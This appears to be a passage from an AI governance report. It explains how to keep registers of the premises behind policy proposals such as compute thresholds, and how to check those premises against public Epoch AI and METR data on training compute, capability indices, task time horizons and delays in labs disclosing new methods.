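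These are expert opinions about risk models, and no experiment supports them. The reasoning applies equally well to governance proposals, but the triggers need work before a register can use them. "Significantly more capable" needs a numerical threshold, or people will argue over whether each release meets it. The failure of a core assumption is a poor trigger because somebody has to run a check to discover it. Some premises also weaken without a triggering event. For example, the premise that few firms can afford a large training run weakens as chips get cheaper. Each entry therefore also needs a review date, and its owner should review it when a trigger occurs or the date arrives, whichever comes first.

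### Working out a review interval

The growth rate of the quantity in a premise gives a reasonable backstop date. Suppose the quantity grows by a factor of g each year, and the premise can be out by a factor of k before the proposal needs to change. The time this takes, in years, is:

T = ln k / ln g

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. A fixed threshold that starts level with the largest training runs therefore falls behind by a factor of ten every T = ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold growth gives a range of 15 to 20 months.

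If a source gives a doubling time, multiplying it by log2 k gives the time a quantity takes to change by a factor of k. METR's doubling time for the time horizon is 3.6 months, so a premise about task length will be out by a factor of ten after about 12 months (3.6 × log2 10, or 3.6 × 3.32). Chip performance per dollar has grown by only 49% a year since 2023, and at that rate it takes nearly six years to change tenfold. A single review date for a whole proposal would therefore be too late for some premises and needlessly early for others.

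Some measures rise by a roughly constant amount each year. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models. A premise that holds only until the ECI has risen by seven points therefore needs a check every six months.

A factor of ten is a generous allowance. If a premise about frontier training compute can be off by only a factor of two, the interval shrinks from 17 months to about five. The owner also has to subtract revision time from the interval. A team that takes six months to revise its proposal should check a 17-month premise after 11 months. If revision takes longer than T, as it might for a law that takes two years to amend, more frequent reviews won't help. The number should instead go in a regulation or schedule that officials can change more quickly.

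The 17-month figure shows only how soon training runs well above the threshold become ordinary. How soon a model below the threshold becomes dangerous depends on how much capability developers get from each operation, so the register needs a separate rate for that premise.

Rates of change can shift, so the register should treat them as premises too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a growth rate doubles, the premises that depend on it need review twice as often.

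### A register for the compute threshold

The example below covers five premises of the senators' framework and uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The owners and signpost values are illustrative.

Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will rise from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. On 5 December 2026, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) drew attention in *backslashN's Shortform* to Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, even counting post-training. A reply points out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more.

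| Claim, to hold until April 2029 | What depends on it | Evidence and its date | Confidence | Signpost and source | Owner and last check | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. No model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP reaches the danger score on the agreed biology test | Using the threshold to decide which models need a licence | Anthropic's statement, relayed by backslashN, December 2026 | Low: some frontier models are below the line | One such model reaches the score in two separate tests; evaluators' reports | Biosecurity lead, 5 December 2026 | Require capability tests below the line |
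| A2. The model with the highest ECI score used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run | Regulating compute at all | Largest known run about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI, 2026 | Medium: many totals are estimates | A model trained with less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP has the highest score; Epoch AI's model database | Compute analyst, 5 December 2026 | Define frontier AI by capability or spending |
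| A3. No more than 50 models exceed 10^26 FLOP | Licensing models one at a time | Projection of over 200 by 2030, Epoch AI | Low: the projected rise is steep | The count reaches 25; Epoch AI's model database | Compute analyst, 5 December 2026 | Fund more staff, or raise the line if A1 holds |
| A4. Added tools and inference compute raise a licensed model's biology score by no more than 10% | Relying on the licence after release | Ord's 2025 estimate that ten times more inference compute can be worth three to ten times more pretraining | Low: users can keep adding both | A retest six months after release shows a larger gain; outside evaluators | Testing lead, 5 December 2026 | Make licences expire and require retests |
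| A5. METR's time horizon grows no more than fourfold in the 12 months Congress needs to act on a report | The duty to study and report | Doubling time of 3.6 months, METR, November 2026 | Very low: this rate gives tenfold growth | The doubling time falls below six months; METR's updates | Lead author, 5 December 2026 | Let the oversight body change the threshold |

A5 has already passed its signpost, so its owner should start the action now. A1 needs an urgent check, because a model that advanced the frontier in 2026 may well reach the danger score. The result also affects A3, because raising the line is safe only if A1 holds.

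### How one author's stated assumptions held up

Some writers on AI governance state their technical assumptions. Leicht wrote *The Politics of Inference Scaling* after OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model but before the company released it. He argued that inference scaling would make inequality, surveillance and national control of AI more prominent in politics. He began by assuming that o3's impressive results were real and usable, and that mostly incremental improvement would follow. He doubted that OpenAI would produce an o4 with a similar jump in mid-2025, mainly because he thought that o3 might owe part of its gain to a better underlying model and that no further jump of that kind was available.

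Leicht's narrow doubt held up, as Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models mentions a small o4-mini but no full o4. His broader assumption can't be settled because he gave no number for "incremental". Since reasoning models appeared, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for non-reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration in several measures at about the same time, though it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. The assumption therefore failed if "incremental" meant progress at the old pace, but may have held if the word meant no sudden leap like the one from o1 to o3.

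The policy argument also depends on premises missing from his opening statement. He expected misuse to become harder in the short term, because anyone wanting the best results would have to spend heavily at one of a few large providers. He warned that costs would soon fall and that lawmakers should not treat this relief as permanent. The warning was sound, since by October 2026 open-weight models were only six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. A register entry would have replaced "soon enough" with a price or a date, so that legislators could tell when the relief was ending.

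Leicht also argued that countries without large data centres could no longer rely on importing models, since they couldn't run them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A given amount of computing power could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work. This weakens his premise if use stays fixed, but not if demand grows just as quickly.

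Forecasts are better templates for a register than most policy essays. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the research organisation GovAI, predicts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, a range anyone can compare with later counts. Epoch AI gives conservative and aggressive scenarios for its 2030 projection and names the three inputs that separate them: investment in the largest training run, the number of models each year, and how many of them come close to the largest run. If the projection goes wrong, readers know which inputs to check. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, describes a yearly review that grades its own past predictions, including a correct one that an open-source model would surpass o1. A governance team could grade its premises in the same way each time it publishes a new version.

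### How registers fail

A register that nobody reads is usually too long or kept too far from the proposal. Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of possible links between parameters grows much faster than the number of parameters, from ten pairs among five parameters to 45 among ten. Links between premises grow in the same way, so an owner with 50 entries has little chance of noticing that two of them depend on each other. The UK guide recommends keeping the log in a central place with an automatic history of changes. This helps the team, but outside readers are more likely to see the weakest two or three premises if they appear on the proposal's first page. If the history shows no changes after several major model releases, probably nobody is using the register.

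People can also fill in a register without revealing much. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public list of its AI systems, finds that the list omits much about uncertainty and officials' discretion. It warns that such registers can create only the appearance of transparency. An assumption register has a different purpose, but its confidence column is just as easy to fill with empty answers. If every entry is marked "medium", the owner probably hasn't thought about what could go wrong.

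Some signposts look precise but depend on facts that outsiders never see, such as "AI doubles the speed of research at a leading laboratory". METR had unusually good access to evidence on this question for its assessment of Anthropic. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, so a signpost based on those would work better than one based on the underlying data. If the owner writes "no data" at two checks in a row, the entry needs a different signpost.

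Many registers are likely to fail because the project ends. The researchers publish, the grant runs out, and the named owner takes another job. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues feared that risk modelling and AI evaluation already had too few resources to keep up with new risks. An organisation can reduce the problem by assigning each entry to a post instead of a person and by agreeing who takes over when the funding stops. It can also give each entry an expiry date, after which the published register marks the claim as unchecked.

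## Checking premises against public data on compute and capabilities

The owner of a register entry needs figures to check it against, and most of the public figures come from Epoch AI and METR. Neither organisation collects its data to test governance proposals, so the owner has to work out which data series is relevant to a premise and how wrong that series could be.

### Matching a series to a premise

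Epoch AI publishes its data for free, mostly as downloadable files. The largest dataset, AI Models, covers more than 3,200 systems since 1950, with their training compute, size, training data, cost and hardware. Three other datasets track AI chips from the manufacturer to the owner and the developer that uses them. Another tracks AI data centres using satellite images and building permits. The benchmark dataset contains results from more than 40 tests of what models can do.

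| Premise | Series that can test it | What the series leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Few models exceed a compute threshold | AI Models | Many recent closed models have no figure |
| A few companies could report most large training runs | AI Chip Owners | Who rents the chips, and for what |
| Most computing power goes into training | AI Chip Users | How much goes into final training runs |
| A government could spot a large training site | AI Data Centers | Training spread over many small sites |
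| The most capable models use the most training compute | AI Models, together with the ECI | Gains from inference compute |
| Models cannot complete long tasks unaided | METR's time horizon | Tasks without checkable answers |
| No model below the threshold could help make a biological weapon | None directly | Almost everything, so the owner needs evaluators' reports |

The senators' framework relies on reports from companies that sell or rent computing power, and the ownership data strengthens one of its premises. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so reports from a few suppliers would cover both companies. But Google and Meta own their chips, so no outside supplier could report on them.

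The premise that most computing power goes into training looks weaker. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D. In 2024, most of OpenAI's R&D compute went into experiments, not final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs, which compute thresholds mainly measure, took less than a quarter of the company's compute.

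Measured growth also depends on the unit. OpenAI's reported capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, a little under tenfold. Epoch AI converts this into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips and finds a rise of about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. A register entry that tracked electricity would therefore miss much of the growth in computing capacity.

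Counting operations per second can mislead in the same way when the premise concerns inference, because the speed of a running model also depends on memory and on communication between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for both. The figure of 4.6-fold yearly growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents comes from this index. At that rate, the capacity would grow 21-fold over two years, compared with about sevenfold for raw computing capacity.

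### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

Commercial secrecy means that leading developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods for models without a reported figure. One works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs because chips spend time waiting for data.

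Epoch AI illustrates this with ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for a day. It did not report the number format, so Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit one, which gives a V100 a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. It also assumed 30% utilisation:

2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

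At 50% utilisation the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22, two-thirds higher.

The other method counts the operations, and Epoch AI prefers it when the details are available. For a language model built on the transformer, the standard design, the usual shortcut is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

For text, each example is a token, which is a word or part of a word. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the parameter count should include only the active parameters.

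The shortcut is approximate. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count for the original 2017 transformer gives about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Applying the shortcut to the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly 40% more, mainly because some of the parameters are in lookup tables that need almost no arithmetic.

Before comparing a compute estimate with a legal threshold, the researcher should check which operations the estimate includes. Epoch AI lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column from training compute, whereas the preamble to the EU's AI Act counts fine-tuning towards the total. A large reinforcement learning stage could fall into either column, depending on how the developer describes it.

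### How likely a model is to be over the line

Epoch AI's main database labels its estimates Confident, Likely or Speculative, which means that the true value should lie, with 90% confidence, within a factor of about 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively. A figure is Confident if the developer reported it directly or if only the utilisation is missing. An estimate is Speculative if it rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for training time and hardware.

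These labels make it possible to calculate the chance that a model exceeds a threshold. Suppose errors are log-normal, so that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If E is the estimate, T the threshold and k the factor for the label, then:

P(true figure > T) = Φ(1.645 × ln(E/T) / ln k)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the middle that enclose 90% of it. For an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the results are:

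| Label | 90% range (FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 10^25 | Chance of exceeding 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 | 99% | 15% |
| Likely | 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 | 87% | 31% |
| Speculative | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27 | 78% | 37% |

If an estimate is five times the European threshold but labeled Speculative, there is still more than a one-in-five chance that the model falls below the threshold. Real estimates can be closer to a threshold. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the figure Speculative, which implies about a 42% chance that the true figure exceeds 10^26. The estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, is 5.8 × 10^24 and labeled Likely. That estimate is below the European threshold, but the model has about a 35% chance of being above it.

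A researcher who wants to know how many models exceed a threshold should therefore add up these probabilities instead of counting the central estimates above the threshold. Ten Speculative estimates of 5 × 10^25 would give an expected count of about eight models above 10^25. The errors may not be independent, because if Epoch AI has misjudged one developer's utilisation, its estimates for several of that developer's models will be wrong in the same direction.

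The labels themselves are rough. Each one reflects the most uncertain of three values (compute, parameters and amount of training data), so the compute figure may be more certain than its label suggests. *Estimation* uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate, while Epoch AI's table of open and closed models marks GPT-4 as Likely. Changing the label from Speculative to Likely raises GPT-4's chance of exceeding 10^25 from 64% to 70%, a small difference for a model so close to the threshold.

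### Estimates that assume the answer

When a developer reveals very little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve relating compute to scores across models for which both are known, then uses the curve to estimate the compute that would normally produce the model's score.

Estimating a model's compute from its benchmark score is a sensible way to fill gaps in the data, but the estimates can't be used to test the premise that compute predicts capability, because the method relies on that premise. If a developer found a much more efficient training method and reached a high score with little compute, its model would be strong evidence against the premise. But the model's estimated compute would be large because its score was high, so the data would not show the exception.

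Epoch AI warns users to exclude compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores from any analysis of compute and benchmarks. The database records the estimation method, so users who know about the problem can easily filter these estimates out. They can still be used to check other premises, such as how many models exceed a compute threshold.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index combines

Single benchmarks stop being useful when the best models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. The ECI avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Its statistical model estimates a capability c for each AI model, and a difficulty d and slope a for each benchmark, so that the expected score is:

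score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on the same scale if each has taken a test in common with a third model.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the frontier's trend of 14 points a year would imply a doubling about every 4.3 months, reasonably close to the 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026.

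The ECI may already be rising faster than that trend. Stewart reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra and above what the earlier trend predicted. That is a rise of 24 points in the 15 months since GPT-5's release in August 2025, or about 19 a year. At that rate, a premise that holds until the ECI rises seven points would need checking about every four months instead of every six. Stewart cautions that Fable's score is a single data point.

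In the same month, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) reports that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For instance, Epoch AI can now give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A signpost such as "an open-weight model overtakes the best closed model" could require, for example, a 90% probability.

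Scores moved by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so the change should not overturn many register entries. Under the formula above, no finite capability produces a score of exactly 100%, so the new calculation has to treat a perfect score as slightly lower. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of how much lower affects the results.

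Saturation also makes the index less precise at the top. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the model to estimate how precisely one score on a hard mathematics test determines the ECI. The margin of error grows from 0.75 points at a score of 50%, which gives an ECI of 161.6, to 4 points at a score of 95%, which gives an ECI of 176. The index needs a steady supply of harder tests, and their quality varies. Stewart reports that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026 and verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to grade the other four.

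### Checking whether compute predicts capability

With both series, a researcher can check the premise behind compute thresholds. The date of release needs to be similar, because training methods improve and a newer model would be expected to do more with less. Epoch AI has compute estimates and scores for these four models from July and August 2025:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | ECI | Range for ECI |
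|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 | 144.4–154.3 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 140.8 | 135.3–148.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |

The two OpenAI models fit the premise. GPT-5 used about 13 times as much compute as gpt-oss-120b and scored nine points higher. Comparisons between developers support it much less. Grok 4 used about 100 times as much compute as Qwen3-235B but scored less than two points higher, and their ranges largely overlap. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute.

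Errors in the estimates probably don't account for the difference in compute. If the errors for Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B are independent and log-normal, there is about an 82% chance that Grok 4 used at least ten times as much compute. But Qwen3-235B's score may overstate its capabilities. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. The researcher should look up each model's estimation method, which this table omits, and repeat the comparison with many more models.

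On this evidence, compute tracks capability fairly well among one developer's models but poorly across developers. This is a problem for legal thresholds, which apply the same number to every developer. Qwen3-235B's estimated compute is about half the European threshold and Grok 4's is 50 times the threshold, yet the two models are barely distinguishable on the ECI. This doesn't mean Qwen3-235B is dangerous, because the ECI measures general capability, not any specific ability to cause harm.

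The same data can test entry A2 in the example register, which fails if a model trained with less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP has the highest ECI. GPT-5 was probably the highest-scoring model when it came out. The central estimate of its training compute is just above that threshold, but the estimate's Speculative label implies about a 45% chance that the true figure was below it. The table has no compute figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. The owner of A2 should record that the premise came close to failing in 2025 and that nobody outside the laboratories can check it for these newer models.

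### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is a measure of difficulty, expressed in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

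AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete much faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, and isn't 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

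METR compares AI agents with capable newcomers, such as freelancers who don't know the project. Its tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, and it finds that agents do worse on messier work. So checking a premise about whether AI can replace an experienced official requires different evidence.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat skilled humans who tried the same tasks.

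The title of their report also warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Those tasks cannot separate two models that can both do nearly all of them. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Longer tasks are scarce, and METR more often has to guess how long they would take a person.

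With few hard tasks left, small decisions in the analysis affect the results more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how this affects forecast checks. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and in March she judged her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her prediction, although it comes from a different set of tasks. A register owner who had marked the forecast as failed in March would have done so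 too early.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their absolute level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested. A premise about growth over 12 months, such as A5, can therefore be checked more reliably than one that names a number of hours.

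A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Current models have time horizons well above 30 minutes, so the finding mostly affects comparisons with older models. Forecasts that extend the trend from those older models should leave out the range from two to 30 minutes.

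### A benchmark that aged in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test set in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that humans could solve every environment and that the best AI models scored under 1%. A governance paper written that spring could reasonably have cited this as evidence that AI still lacked a basic human ability.

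OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, a result that ARC Prize verified and Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A paper that took a year from first draft to publication would have been wrong before it came out.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so the ranking of the two models depends on which GPT-6.2 Astra score a reader uses.

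The adapted setup is more relevant to a premise about what a determined user could get out of a model, because such a user would also adapt the tools around it. The standard setup is better for comparing developers. Either result disproves the claim that AI cannot do this kind of task, so a register entry based on the March figure has failed whichever result its owner uses.

### When measures disagree

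Several proposals assume that open-weight models will lag behind the best closed ones, giving governments time to prepare before anyone can download a model with a dangerous capability. An example is the premise that "governments will have at least five months between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it".

This premise no longer holds on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the frontier since January 2026. It still holds on Epoch AI's separate index of cyber capabilities, where the gap is six to seven months. If open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more than other developers do, the true gap in general capabilities is longer than four months.

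Different ways of measuring the lag on the same index can give different results. The average gap on the ECI was eight points, which the frontier would take nearly seven months to cover at 14 points a year. A lag measured directly in months may differ from that figure, because new models arrive at irregular intervals and scores rise in jumps. The register should therefore name the index, the unit and the method of calculation.

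The cyber figure is the better one for a proposal about hacking. But if the proposal assumes that open-weight models cannot carry out serious attacks, lag estimates cannot settle whether that is true, because a model can be far behind the frontier and still be dangerous. A direct test is more informative. Epoch AI ran one with GLM 5.3, the top open-weight model on its cyber index. Stewart reports that the model built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human input. The researchers ran the experiment offline and could not repeat the result with Chrome.

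Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. A proposal that assumes "advanced AI will remain expensive to run" therefore needs to specify the task and the level of performance.

### Common mistakes with public data

The easiest mistake is to quote an old chart. A researcher using a May 2026 copy of METR's page would miss the new tasks, the 27-hour result and the faster doubling time. A data supplier's own summaries can also be out of date. Epoch AI's overview of its findings lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest known AI data centre, while a November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the largest. Definitions also change. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the confidence labels have stood for 90% intervals only since June 2024.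 The first sign of outdated data is usually a citation that doesn't give the data's date, and downloading the file again fixes the problem.

People also tend to repeat estimates as facts. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and its estimate could easily appear in a policy paper as "xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP", as if the company had announced it. Epoch labels the estimate Speculative, which implies about a 22% chance that the true figure is below 10^26 FLOP, and there may be larger runs that developers haven't disclosed. A compute figure with no range, label or source probably started as somebody's estimate.

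Public data series cover what is easy to measure, so a premise can be wrong about something they don't measure. Benchmarks tend to use tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning also works best, so they may exaggerate the overall pace of progress. METR has added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried handing real tasks from its own work to six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

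Measurement can also miss dangerous models. A model that excels in only one field, such as biology, may get a low ECI because the index favours broad ability. METR doesn't test every release, and in May 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If a register's signposts all rely on general scores, its owner might see no change when a specialised model passes the danger level.

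Most of the checks in this section rely on Epoch AI, so a mistake or bias there would affect many premises at once. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists about $50 million in donations with stated amounts, roughly $48 million of it from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI has also done work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and the EU's AI Office, and it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. *What is Epoch* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's best-known benchmark.

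Epoch AI says it considers editorial independence when choosing partners, discloses industry sponsorship of its research, and makes no policy recommendations. These are good safeguards, and open data allows others to find errors, as Tim H did with the ECI. A second source is still worth having for any premise that could invalidate a proposal if wrong. METR is the obvious choice for capabilities, though it is not entirely independent of Epoch AI, which helped it build a software engineering benchmark in 2025. Good alternatives are harder to find for training compute, but a researcher can at least redo the estimate from the chips, training time and utilisation, and see which assumption would have to change to put the model on the other side of the threshold.

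## Allowing for what laboratories keep secret

Public data covers only what developers have released or disclosed. Unreleased work at a laboratory can therefore disprove a premise while every public chart still supports it, and even a careful register owner will mark the premise as sound. Outsiders can't remove the delay between a development and its disclosure, but they can estimate its length, look for indirect evidence of unreleased work, and word the premise to allow for the delay.

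### The stages of detection lag

The detection lag for a new training method has up to four stages. A developer discovers that the method works, then releases a model that shows what it can do. Somebody publishes a recipe, meaning a description good enough for others to repeat the method. A governance researcher then works out which proposals the change affects. Reasoning models are a well-documented example:

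| Event | Date | Months since discovery | Reliability of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal discovery | By mid-November 2023 | 0 | Weak |
| Release of o1 | 12 September 2024 | 10 | Firm |
| First governance analyses | The following week | 10 | Firm |
| DeepSeek publishes the recipe for R1 | January 2025 | 14 | Firm |
| Ord's full-length governance paper | 12 February 2025 | 15 | Firm |

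The evidence for the discovery date is a remark and a leak. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling a summit that the company had made a discovery "in the last couple of weeks". Reuters then reported that a secret OpenAI project called Q* had solved school-level maths problems, and that staff had warned the board about it in a letter. Reuters was unable to see the letter, according to Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project*.

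*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats Q* as the start of o1, which implies that OpenAI kept the method secret for ten months. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the researchers recall the moment when a model began to notice its own mistakes and backtrack, but they don't say when it happened. If it was in the spring of 2024, OpenAI kept a working method secret for closer to five months.

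The later dates are easier to confirm. Metz (2024) reported the release of o1 on the day it happened. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 the following January with a paper on its use of reinforcement learning. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) examined how the shift from pretraining to inference could affect governance.

Others saw a problem for governance before Ord did. Hyperdimensional's *An Extraordinary Alien*, a newsletter article from the week after o1's release, argued that o1 had broken assumptions behind compute thresholds. CSET (2024) pointed out in its newsletter of 19 September that o1's performance improved with inference compute. These writers could see the problem without knowing the recipe for o1, because OpenAI had published a chart showing that the model did better when it ran for longer before answering. The recipe mattered for a different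 premise, that only a few rich American companies could build such a model.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the time between the end of GPT-4's training and its release at 218 days. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training compute at release, so outsiders could test the model but could not check what resources had gone into building it.

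The delay affects careful authors too. Heim and Koessler left post-training out of their compute count, though they knew it could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They thought post-training used little compute, which fit the evidence published by August 2024, but a month later OpenAI released o1, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

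The one public warning came on 15 July, when TechCentral's *OpenAI's next model may be capable of reasoning* (2024) carried an agency report about Strawberry, the OpenAI project that became o1. A researcher who saw it had two months before o1's release to ask which premises a reasoning model might invalidate.

### Estimating the delay for a new premise

The lag for a particular premise is roughly:

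L = s + r + a

Here s is the time between discovery and the first public evidence, r is the further wait for a recipe, and a is the time needed for analysis. For reasoning models, the full sum was about 10 + 4 + 1 = 15 months. If a premise concerns only what AI can do, r is zero.

Recent cases suggest a smaller s. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic released its Fable model about 114 days after it finished training Mythos, which they treat as Fable's internal predecessor, though they had to assume the date when training ended. If s is four months, r is up to five months (roughly how long open models now take to catch up) and a is one month, a change in who can build a capability would take up to ten months to reach governance research.

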